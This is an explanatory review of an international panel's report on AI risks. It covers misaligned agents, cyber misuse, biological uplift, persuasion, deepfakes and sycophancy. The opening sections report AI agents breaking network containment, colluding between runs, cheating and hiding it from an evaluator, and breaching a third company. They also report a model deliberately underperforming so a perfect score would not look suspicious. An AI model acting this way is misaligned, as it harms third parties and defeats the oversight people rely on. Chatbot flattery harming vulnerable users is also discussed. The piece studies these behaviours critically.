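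Højmark and colleagues collected signs of such behaviour from several developers. In one case that Anthropic documented, a version of Claude Mythos got a test's answers without permission and deliberately handed in a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Developers who read only what a model writes can therefore miss some of these cases.

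### Ability and opportunity

An agent with an unintended goal does little harm if it loses track of its work after ten minutes. But time horizons have grown, and agents can now carry out long plans. Bengio describes a trained agent as an approximate search for the actions most likely to achieve its goals, and a larger model with more training searches better. Greater ability could also help an agent understand what people meant, but that makes it safer only if its training has rewarded doing what they meant.

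The environment includes everything an agent can reach, such as tools, passwords, network connections and other agents, as well as the monitoring around it. This is the condition companies control most directly, since they can decide whether a model has an internet connection but can't directly inspect its goals.

Tests of hacking ability make containment harder. To find out whether an agent can break into software, evaluators have to give it software to attack and let it work unsupervised. The computer scientist Cal Newport points out in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* that ExploitGym, the benchmark in the OpenAI case, deliberately runs without human involvement. The agents it tests therefore most need strong containment.

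### What happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face

According to the panel's brief, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got past network restrictions between May and July 2026 and communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and another company. No person directed the individual steps.

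METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, investigated the agents' activity from 26 June to 13 July. SC Media UK reported in *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* that many of the agents' messages to one another were about ExploitGym tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, and ways to trick the automated scorer. The investigators concluded that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this and seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the scorer worked.

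Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had found and contained an intruder, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were responsible. The disclosed damage was limited to several credentials and some internal datasets, according to Scientific American. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had altered its public models, though it was still checking whether partner or customer data were affected.

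OpenAI at first treated the intrusion mainly as a security problem. It later wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that models had caused it by resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, and that the main contributor was a highly capable model used only inside the company.

The panel accepts both readings. It calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation and immediate lesson". It is more concerned that current training methods can give agents goals of their own, and that such agents may knowingly break safety rules and hide what they have done. The panel doesn't predict severe loss of control or estimate its probability or timing. But it says this uncertainty isn't evidence that agents will stay controllable, and it argues that stopping these agents doesn't guarantee that people could stop more capable ones.

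This seems right, but the claim in the panel's press release that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling" is stronger than one incident can support, particularly this one. Ordinary safeguards failed at OpenAI, but they eventually worked at Hugging Face, which noticed the intruder and shut it out.

### The case against reading too much into it

Many of the laboratory results come from contrived situations. A researcher writes a scenario in which a model is about to be replaced, gives the model a goal and an easy way to misbehave, and publishes the striking transcripts. Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied heavily on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. Herbert Terrace,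 who taught signs to a chimpanzee called Nim, at first believed that Nim was forming sentences, but after studying video recordings he concluded that Nim was mostly imitating his teachers and responding to their prompts.

A shutdown test can have the same flaw. If researchers instruct an agent both to finish a task and to allow a shutdown, it has to disobey one of the instructions. If it doesn't allow the shutdown, that may mean only that the researchers didn't make clear which instruction took priority.

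Language models are especially easy to misread because they write fluently about motives. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, accuse the panel of disclaiming humanlike minds in AI and then describing them anyway. For example, the panel writes that agents "willingly" risked getting no reward to benefit the group, which the agents' messages called a "sacrifice". Tucker and colleagues argue that such messages reflect only what is plausible given the training data and the context. Millions of stories contain a character who makes a sacrifice for the team, so a model can continue such a story without having a motive. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, a 2025 paper, goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

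On this view, the summer's events need no new kind of explanation. OpenAI built a system for breaking into computers, set it tasks with no legitimate solution and contained it badly. Newport blames the company's sloppiness and sees no surprising new capability. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn that talk of rogue agents could draw attention away from what OpenAI's managers decided, giving the company a defence in the current investigations by the US Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general.

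Stealing some credentials is also far from causing a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours, in *'Warning shots' for AI*, warns that loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. For that to happen, agents would have to keep their access after being discovered, get money or computing power, withstand determined efforts to remove them, and have a goal that requires all this. The agents at OpenAI were apparently trying to get a better score on a test. Each further step may be unlikely, and the probabilities multiply. If there were four steps, each with a one-in-five chance given the one before, the chance of all four happening would be 0.16%.

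### How far the replies succeed

The objection that a test is contrived is strongest against single transcripts. Højmark and colleagues avoid much of it because they compare two copies of the same model, include a control authority, and try the method on models whose loyalties they already know. This is close to the rigor that the ape studies lacked. The shutdown tests still need similar controls of their own.

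The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, but Hugging Face is a real company, and no one had written the break-in as a story for the agents to act out. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* that it closely fits an existing prediction that rewarding success at tasks would produce agents that pursue success in ways their creators didn't intend. The agents' job was to hack, as Newport says, but it didn't include hacking a third party to learn about the scorer.

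Bengio responds to the criticism that such language humanises AI by comparing "the system seeks reward" with "the plant seeks sunlight". Nobody thinks the plant has a wish, but the phrase correctly describes which way it will grow. The comparison works for reward-seeking, where changing a model's beliefs about the grader changes what it does. It supports the word "sacrifice" less well, because an agent that sought only its own reward shouldn't have given any up. The panel therefore needs an additional explanation, such as a goal the agents shared or imitation of human teamwork. If the panel can choose between these after seeing what the agents did, then saying they have a "goal" doesn't help much to predict their behaviour.

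The argument about corporate blame is compatible with the panel's. OpenAI chose the training, the tasks and the containment, so a court can hold it responsible whether or not its agents were misaligned. A finding of misalignment might strengthen the case against a company that had been warned about it. But engineers need to know the cause, not just who is liable, to decide whether better network security is enough or whether they also have to change how they train models.

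There have been other incidents. In *Import AI 472* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, describes an earlier case in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki in mid-June. The agents shared answers and ways around their restrictions, although they were only supposed to read the internet. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident. In August, a British safety evaluation found that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorised actions online, as Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. These cases make it less likely that a single careless setup is the explanation, but they are not fully independent evidence because the companies train their models in similar ways.

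The sceptics are right that nobody has shown agents taking the later steps towards catastrophe. But multiplying small chances is a poor guide here, because the same increase in ability would make every step easier. If each of the four chances rose from 20% to 50%, the chance of all four steps happening would rise from 0.16% to over 6%.

### What would separate the two views

Better containment, solvable tasks and clear rules should stop agents from trying to cheat if the incident was mainly a security failure. If training has given agents the wrong goals, they will keep trying even when better containment stops them from succeeding. Companies should therefore count attempts as well as breaches, because attempts could increase even if there are no breaches.

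Shutdown tests could vary the instructions given to the agent. If an agent stops resisting once the instructions say that shutdown takes priority, its resistance was probably due to confusion. Resistance would be much harder to explain away if it continued after the agent had finished its task and had no more points to win.

Researchers could also repeat the Højmark experiment on released models that have had safety training. A gap near zero would be reassuring, and a gap that grew from one generation to the next would support the panel. Researchers can intervene on a model's internal activity to settle what agents' messages mean. Anthropic did something like this with Claude Fable 5, according to Højmark and colleagues, and found that suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its score in training. If similar interventions on a supposed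 motive changed nothing, the sceptics' view that the words are just plausible text would be much more credible.

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes warning levels for how close a catastrophe is, from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental compromise of the mechanisms of control). A scale like this is useful if people agree in advance what counts at each level. Both sides could then say what would change their minds, such as reaching a particular level for sceptics or a certain number of quiet years for those who are worried.

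However, it takes many test runs to show that an agent rarely misbehaves. If it misbehaves in none of n independent runs, they show with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without misbehavior, and even those prove little if the model could tell it was being tested. Records from ordinary use would be better evidence, but the companies hold them. Clark reported that in September 2026 OpenAI was still working out when and how to share such incidents.

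## Deliberate misuse: cyberattacks, biological threats and mass persuasion

In deliberate misuse, a user wants to cause harm and an AI system does what the user wants. The Hugging Face break-in was different because nobody told the agents to do it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI worries mainly about private actors with little training, who might use AI for fraud, hacking, disinformation or biological attacks. Until now, most people with such aims have lacked the expertise or the helpers to do much damage. The danger from AI depends on how much of that expertise and help it provides, and the evidence on this is much better for hacking than for biology.

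### Why finding a flaw helps both sides

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone crash it, read its data or take control of it. Whoever finds one can report it so that the developers can write a fix (a patch), or can write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the mistake. Both uses start with the same search, in which someone reads the code, guesses where it might fail and tests the guess, and the code doesn't show how that person will use the result.

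Until recently, a shortage of experts held back both attackers and defenders. Few people can read a large program well enough to find its subtle mistakes, so some survive for decades. AI removes much of this constraint for both.

The work differs after the discovery. An attacker needs one working exploit and one machine that still has the flaw. Defenders have to confirm the flaw, fix it without breaking anything else and get every user to install the patch. If both sides learn of a flaw on the same day, the last users to update are exposed for

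exposure = time to write the patch + time to install it − time to build an exploit

Suppose developers need 14 days to write a patch and users take up to 30 more to install it. If building an exploit takes 60 days, everyone installs the patch before the exploit is ready. If AI cuts those 60 days to five, the slowest users are exposed for 39 days, even though the defenders are no slower.

### Mythos and the restricted programme of April 2026

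The panel's main example is Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic decided not to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

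The panel and Anthropic describe a third example differently. Anthropic says the model found several flaws in the core of Linux by itself and combined them to take full control of a machine. The panel says a model worked from flaws that were already public. The model may well have done both, but the panel's version is arguably more worrying for ordinary users, because it means a published flaw can quickly become a working attack on everyone who hasn't installed the patch.

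Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders a head start. It gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model.

One of the two measurements the panel cites for the improvement is CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which an agent has to reproduce a known vulnerability in real software. The best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. The previous generation of models had reached 66.6%, so the rise to 83.1% roughly halved the share of tasks that models failed. Because the vulnerabilities were already known, the benchmark is better evidence about exploiting known flaws than about finding new ones.

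The other measurement comes from Firefox, whose maker, Mozilla, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. The panel calls this a 1,000% surge, which is too low. The rise is 1,310% from 30 bugs a month and more than 2,000% from 20.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes nearly three quarters of the 423 to Mythos Preview, with 271 in one release and roughly another 37 in others. Outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla found the rest with other models and older methods. Mozilla had also built software that makes a model prove each suspected bug with a working test, which filters out false alarms. Fixes had already reached 60 to 70 a month in February and March, before the Mythos release. This makes it hard to say how much of the jump is due to the new model and how much to Mozilla's better use of models in general.

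The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), denying that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and complaining that Anthropic withholds the details needed to check. The CyberGym scores are some evidence against his claim. Anthropic also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. But if Schneier is right, restricting one model protects the public less than it seems to, because attackers could find many of the same flaws with models they can already get.

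Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as highly severe, but an attacker usually has to combine several bugs to get through Firefox's layers of protection. Mozilla's engineers saw the models repeatedly try an escape route that an earlier redesign had closed. Unlike a patch for a single bug, that redesign blocked a whole class of attacks, including ones nobody had thought of yet.

### More flaws than people can fix

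*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's first progress update on the project, reports that by late May the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, and that the bottleneck was now fixing flaws rather than finding them. Developers had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. Volunteers maintain many of these projects, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. The company noted that it was too early to expect most of the patches, since developers conventionally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public.

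There were still few fixes after nearly five months. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, went through Anthropic's public ledger. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixes among 26,153 findings, or 0.8%. That percentage somewhat understates the progress of the people making the fixes, because nobody had yet told them about most of the findings. They had fixed about 9% of the roughly 2,300 findings that Anthropic had reported and not withdrawn. Anthropic's dashboard lists 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two totals. Even at the pace implied by the dashboard's total, clearing the open reports would take around two years.

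Garrity also found that Claude overrates how serious software flaws are. Of the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Overrated flaws waste scarce time because someone has to look at them before more urgent work.

In the long run, the same tools should favour defenders. A patched flaw stays patched, and developers, unlike attackers, can check new code before its release. The dangerous period comes before that, while models find old flaws faster than people can fix them. Restricting access to the strongest models is meant to shorten this period. In October 2026, Anthropic replaced the partner list with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for. Such restrictions help only for a limited time, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

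### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in The Record that software makers were issuing patches at record rates in September, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that month that attacks would probably grow, because automated defences were less mature than automated attacks. One likely reason defences lag is that mistakes can do more harm to defenders. An attacker whose agent fails can try the next target, but a hospital whose defensive agent shuts down the wrong server may harm patients. Hostile text can also mislead a defender's agent.

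On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used agent software that security testers had developed for legitimate work, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Such a tool was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October (Newsweek, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*).

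The best available number comes from Japan, whose privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. *Double Trouble* (2026), on the Japanese site Nippon.com, reports that many of these breaches are thought to involve AI, but breach reports rarely show what tools the intruder used.

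The NCSC emphasised that none of the weaknesses were new, that the attacks were easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This is reassuring for well-run organisations. But an attack doesn't have to be novel to do more harm than before. It pays when

q × V > C

where q is the chance of success, V what the attacker gains from it and C the cost of trying. Suppose a small clinic would yield $20,000 and an attempt has a 1% chance of working. The expected gain is $200, so the clinic is safe from a criminal whose time is worth $500 a day and vulnerable to one who can run an agent for $5. Many organisations have been protected by being too small to bother with, and cheap agents take away that protection.

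A week later, on 1 December, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which had a different tone. It followed a test in which two models solved the hardest simulated network the AI Security Institute had built. The testers had not planted a flaw for the models to find, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours.

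The NCSC's two warnings are compatible because the November one described what ordinary criminals were doing with cheap tools, while the December one described what the strongest models could do in a test. If cheap models keep catching up with the strongest ones, "nothing novel" will be a less accurate description of attacks in 2027 than of those in autumn 2026.

### Biological threats

The panel writes that studies show AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and using engineered biological agents. But in the same passage, it says science cannot yet establish how large this danger is, or under what conditions it could lead to a deliberately caused pandemic.

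Both can be true, because expertise is only one obstacle. A would-be attacker also needs materials, equipment, practical skill and time to work unnoticed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone has a 10% chance of acquiring the knowledge, a 10% chance of getting the materials and a 5% chance of managing the laboratory work. The chance of doing all three is one in 2,000. If AI raised the chance of acquiring the knowledge to 50%, the overall chance would be one in 400. Success would still be unlikely, but five times as likely as before, even with the other obstacles unchanged.

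Nobody can measure such a change from real events, because very few people try. Researchers instead test how much AI helps novices with harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills. The most direct evidence is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), in which 153 people with little experience attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with language models and the internet and others with the internet alone. Only 5.2% of those with language models and 6.6% of those without completed the core set of tasks, so the models made no detectable difference to the main result.

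That result offers limited reassurance. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have hindered novices slightly or more than doubled their chances of success. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which were far weaker than those of late 2026. Governments would learn more from repeating it with current models than from another written exam on which models outscore biologists, because novices mostly fail for lack of practical skill.

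Several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In November 2026, Anthropic released a single model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards for biology, while biomedical researchers can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. This resembles the arrangement for hacking, but the case for restricting access before anybody has proved the danger is stronger in biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than the two weeks in which a software company can patch a flaw.

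Other defences don't depend on the model. Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers and the sequences they request, and health authorities can watch for unusual outbreaks. These measures work regardless of where an attacker got the knowledge, including from an open-weight model whose safeguards somebody has removed.

### What "51% more persuasive" means

Campaigns could mass-produce propaganda cheaply long before AI, but they needed a human canvasser to listen to each person's objections and answer them. A chatbot can hold millions of these conversations at once.

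The panel writes that further training can make a model up to 51% more persuasive and that prompting can add another 27%. The figures come from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a study in Science with almost 77,000 participants in Britain. People discussed a political issue with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. The researchers compared these ratings with a control group's.

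Both percentages are relative gains, so they mean little without the starting effect. With a basic instruction to persuade, the models moved opinion by 8.3 points on average. With the best instruction, which told them to supply plenty of facts and evidence, they moved it by 10.6 points, a gain of 27%. Similarly, a 51% gain on an effect of 8 points would raise it to about 12 points, which doesn't mean that half the audience changed sides. The two percentages come from separate comparisons, so they can't simply be added, although the panel's wording suggests they can. When the researchers combined the methods that worked best, the effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average version of the experiment.

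The panel also cites a shift of up to 25 points among voters who began on the other side. That effect is large, but the model was optimised to persuade, and the participants had agreed to take part and answered immediately afterwards. Over a third of the effect of one model's conversations remained a month later.

The more persuasive versions were also less accurate. The panel reports that reviewers rated 15% to 40% of the claims from optimised models as probable misinformation, and that false claims were as persuasive as true ones. This fits how language models can be fluent without being accurate, since rewarding a model for producing many convincing facts does little to stop it from inventing some when it runs out of real ones. But persuasion by AI is not always harmful. Two of the studies the panel cites on its dangers found that conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in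 conspiracy theories.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), a study by researchers from the AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. Donations are stronger evidence than ratings on a scale, because people had to give up their own money.

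A November experiment gave a very different result. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

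The most likely explanation is the amount of persuasion people are exposed to. People mostly ask chatbots about recipes, homework and work emails, so a chatbot with a hidden agenda has few chances to promote it, while an open debate is all arguments. This suggests that AI is very persuasive once it has someone's attention, and that getting attention is now the main obstacle.

A small effect on many voters can shift average opinion more than a large effect on a few. If a campaign gets 1% of voters into a conversation that moves their opinion by 10 points, the average across the electorate shifts by 0.1 points. If 40% of voters use an assistant that covertly moves them by one point, the average shifts by 0.4 points, four times as much. But only a company that runs a very popular assistant, or someone able to tamper with it, could use the second method. Changing a voter's opinion on one policy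 also may not change their vote.

### Deepfakes, convenient denials and invented majorities

The panel is also concerned that people will stop being able to tell what is real. A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording made with AI. Most deepfake videos are sexual and target women, but the panel discusses their use in politics too, where they can do damage even if nobody believes them.

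Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on a genuine recording can call it fake. This is known as the "liar's dividend". The panel defines the idea but leaves out the most useful finding from one of its sources. *The liar's dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Falsely dismissing a true story as misinformation helped politicians keep support when the scandal was reported in text, but it largely failed when there was video. People still trusted video at the time of the experiments, but that trust may weaken as fake videos become more common. Repeating the experiments would show whether it has.

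"Synthetic consensus" means using AI to make it look as though many people agree when they don't. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, so one person running 5,000 convincing accounts could make a fringe view look normal. The size of such a campaign used to be limited by staff, because people had to write the posts and keep each character consistent. The panel relies on *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), a short article in Science that mainly warns of what could happen. There is much less evidence of how often this happens or how well it works.

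The panel contradicts itself somewhat on elections. Early in its report, it writes that there are documented cases of deepfakes "heavily" influencing elections. Later, in a more detailed and careful account, it notes that experts disagree about whether the examples amount to AI-enabled interference.

In the United States, robocalls with a cloned voice of President Biden told people not to vote in New Hampshire's 2024 primary. The authorities fined the consultant responsible $6 million, although a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. Fake audio of an opposition politician also spread shortly before an earlier parliamentary election in another country. The panel gives no evidence that either recording changed the result.

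The most dramatic case, Romania's annulled presidential election of 2024, was mainly about whether TikTok's algorithm favored one candidate. Test accounts reportedly saw several times as much content supporting that candidate as content supporting a rival. TikTok disputed this, and the role of its recommendations is still part of a legal dispute. Even if the finding is right, the same thing could have happened with entirely genuine videos.

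The panel also cites a count of 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. That is about two per country in a year when more than 70 countries held or planned national elections. Researchers will have missed some, and the technology has improved greatly since, but the count gives no reason to think that deepfakes decided many of those elections.

Defences against political manipulation are less developed than those against hacking. Developers can add a hidden watermark to their models' output, but someone who runs an open-weight model can leave it out. A survey of 23 countries by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that few had a national strategy against disinformation. The panel wants governments to look beyond individual posts to the systems that target and amplify them. The persuasion experiments offer some support for this, since the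 same model's persuasiveness varied greatly with how its developers trained and instructed it. An auditor could test a popular chatbot for a hidden slant by asking it about the same policy thousands of times. That wouldn't catch a small open model that someone had privately trained to persuade, and the panel reports that such models can be as persuasive as the largest ones.

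## Harm to users, children and rights

Chatbots can also mislead people through sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users regardless of accuracy. It can arise without anyone intending it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls sycophancy a systemic risk and links it to severe mental health crises.

### How a chatbot learns to agree

Developers commonly show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train a "reward model" to predict these choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r such that

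P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two answers are equally accurate but only one agrees with the user, and people pick that one 60% of the time, its score ends up ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than the other's.

The developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty of strength β for straying from its earlier behaviour. In the standard version of this training, the ideal result multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.41/β). With β = 0.1, the odds rise nearly 60-fold, so a chatbot that agreed half the time before training agrees 98% of the time afterwards. These numbers are invented to illustrate how training can turn a mild preference for agreement into near-constant agreement.

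The panel writes that chatbots developed flattery "to prolong interactions and create emotional attachment", which suggests a deliberate plan. Their training explains the flattery without such a plan, although a company that also rewarded long conversations would probably strengthen the tendency.

### What agreement does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) tested 11 models on three kinds of material. On ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do far more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful actions, such as lying or forging a signature. The Decoder describes one post whose writer had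 left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. Reddit readers favoured the reply that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up.

The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users "49% more often" than humans. This seems to mean 49 percentage points, the average of three gaps (48, 51 and 47), because a relative increase can't be calculated from the 0% that Reddit readers scored. On requests for advice, people endorsed the user 39% of the time, so the models' rate would then be about 87%, not the 58% that a relative increase of 49% would give.

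Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an agreeable or a critical chatbot, over eight rounds. On seven-point scales, those with the agreeable chatbot felt about one point (25%) more in the right than those with the critical one, and were half a point (10%) less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where endorsement made people feel 43% to 62% more in the right and 21% to 28% less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those whose behaviour had been endorsed apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those whose behaviour had been criticised.

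These judgements did not differ significantly by whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, or by whether participants thought a person had written it. Labelling replies as AI-generated therefore probably won't help much. The agreeable replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may be how they caused harm.

The experiments compared replies that agreed with the user with replies that criticised them. They had no neutral group, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was right, and a person who was badly treated may be right not to apologise. The imagined disputes avoid this problem because other people had already judged the user to be in the wrong. All the experiments measured intentions right after one exchange, so they can't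 show whether friendships suffer over months.

Participants rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the chatbot again. A company that makes its chatbot more candid may therefore lose users to one that doesn't. The models tested, including GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, are old by late-2026 standards. Newer models may flatter users less, but the companies that make them still have the same commercial incentive.

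### Companions and unofficial therapists

Many people now take personal problems to chatbots. In *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health*, 24% of a representative sample of US adults said they used language models for their mental health. The Reuters report *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* describes a survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in four countries. Among respondents, 51% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 68% with friends and 37% with a psychologist.

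More than 93% of the young Americans who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice found it helpful, according to the Brown University School of Public Health (2025). The panel reports that chatbots can reduce loneliness in the short term about as much as talking to a person does. Fewer than half of Americans who need mental health care get it, so the alternative to a chatbot is often no help at all.

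But a helpful therapist sometimes disagrees with a patient. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association says in Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* that therapy involves "gentle friction". A patient convinced that all their friends secretly hate them may feel better when a chatbot agrees, but end up worse off. Users' high satisfaction with chatbots is therefore weak evidence that chatbots help them. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University surveyed 1,000 Americans who use chatbots socially. More than a third said their chatbot agreed with them too much, and a majority expected AI to deepen loneliness.

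The panel favours tools limited to tasks they do reliably, and says US regulators have approved several AI-based assistants for mental health. Approval for one defined use is better evidence than popularity, but it doesn't apply to a general chatbot. To support the value of limited tools, the panel cites a French ministry's page on mental health as a national cause, which isn't evidence that they work.

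### The "9% of interactions"

The panel also writes that studies "document harmful responses in 9% of interactions". The figure almost certainly comes from a survey the panel cites nearby, described in Sentio University's *ChatGPT may be the largest provider of mental health support* (2025). Researchers questioned 499 US adults who had an ongoing mental health condition and had used language models. The 9% is the share of people who had ever received a harmful or inappropriate reply, at most a few dozen. About half of them called the reply factually incorrect, and four said a model had encouraged harmful behaviour.

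Harm in 9% of conversations is a much higher rate than harm to 9% of users. If each conversation had an independent 9% chance of including a harmful reply, 99% of users would get at least one within 50 conversations (1 − 0.91⁵⁰). If 9% of users get at least one in 50 conversations, the rate per conversation is about 0.2%.

The true rate may not be 0.2%, because the survey didn't count conversations and users can report only the harm they recognise. Someone whose chatbot has flattered them into a bad decision may well rate the chatbot as excellent. The survey also found that 63% of users said their mental health had improved, but this result has a similar weakness, because people who found chatbots useless had probably stopped using them. To measure harm per conversation, clinicians would have to read a random sample of real conversations, which would raise privacy problems.

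### What poor mental health among users can show

In *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health*, the adults who used language models for their mental health had poorer mental health and a lower quality of life than those who did not.

Chatbots may make people feel worse, but people who already feel bad may also be more likely to use them. If 20% of adults were in poor mental health, and 40% of them asked a chatbot for help compared with 20% of everyone else, a third of users would be in poor mental health but only 16% of non-users, even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. Something else, such as moving to a town where they know nobody, could also lead people both to feel worse and to use chatbots. The same problem affects any survey that finds more loneliness among users of AI companions.

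To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people over time or, better, assign chatbots at random. Whatever the cause, the correlation suggests that these users are more vulnerable than average, so companies should make their chatbots safe for people in severe distress.

### Deaths and lawsuits

The panel says in its executive summary that sycophantic AI "has been linked to" severe incidents "including documented deaths". In the body of the report, it refers instead to allegations in court cases that chatbots contributed to suicides. The second wording is the accurate one, because the deaths are real but the courts have to decide what part the chatbots played in them.

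In September 2025, Megan Garcia testified to a US Senate subcommittee about her 14-year-old son, who had died by suicide. According to her testimony, a companion chatbot had drawn him into an intense, sexualised fantasy relationship. When he disclosed severe distress, the chatbot stayed in character, didn't suggest professional help and alerted nobody.

More than a billion people use chatbots every week, so many people who die by suicide will have used one recently, whether or not it played a part. Counting these deaths therefore can't establish an effect. Transcripts are better evidence because a court can read how a chatbot responded to a person in danger, although it will still be hard to prove what would have happened otherwise. By contrast, one person in the Sentio University survey credited a model with talking them out of suicide. Individual cases don't show how often chatbots help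 or harm, but a company doesn't need to know that to see that a chatbot should stop any role-play and direct a suicidal user to human help.

### Sexual images of children

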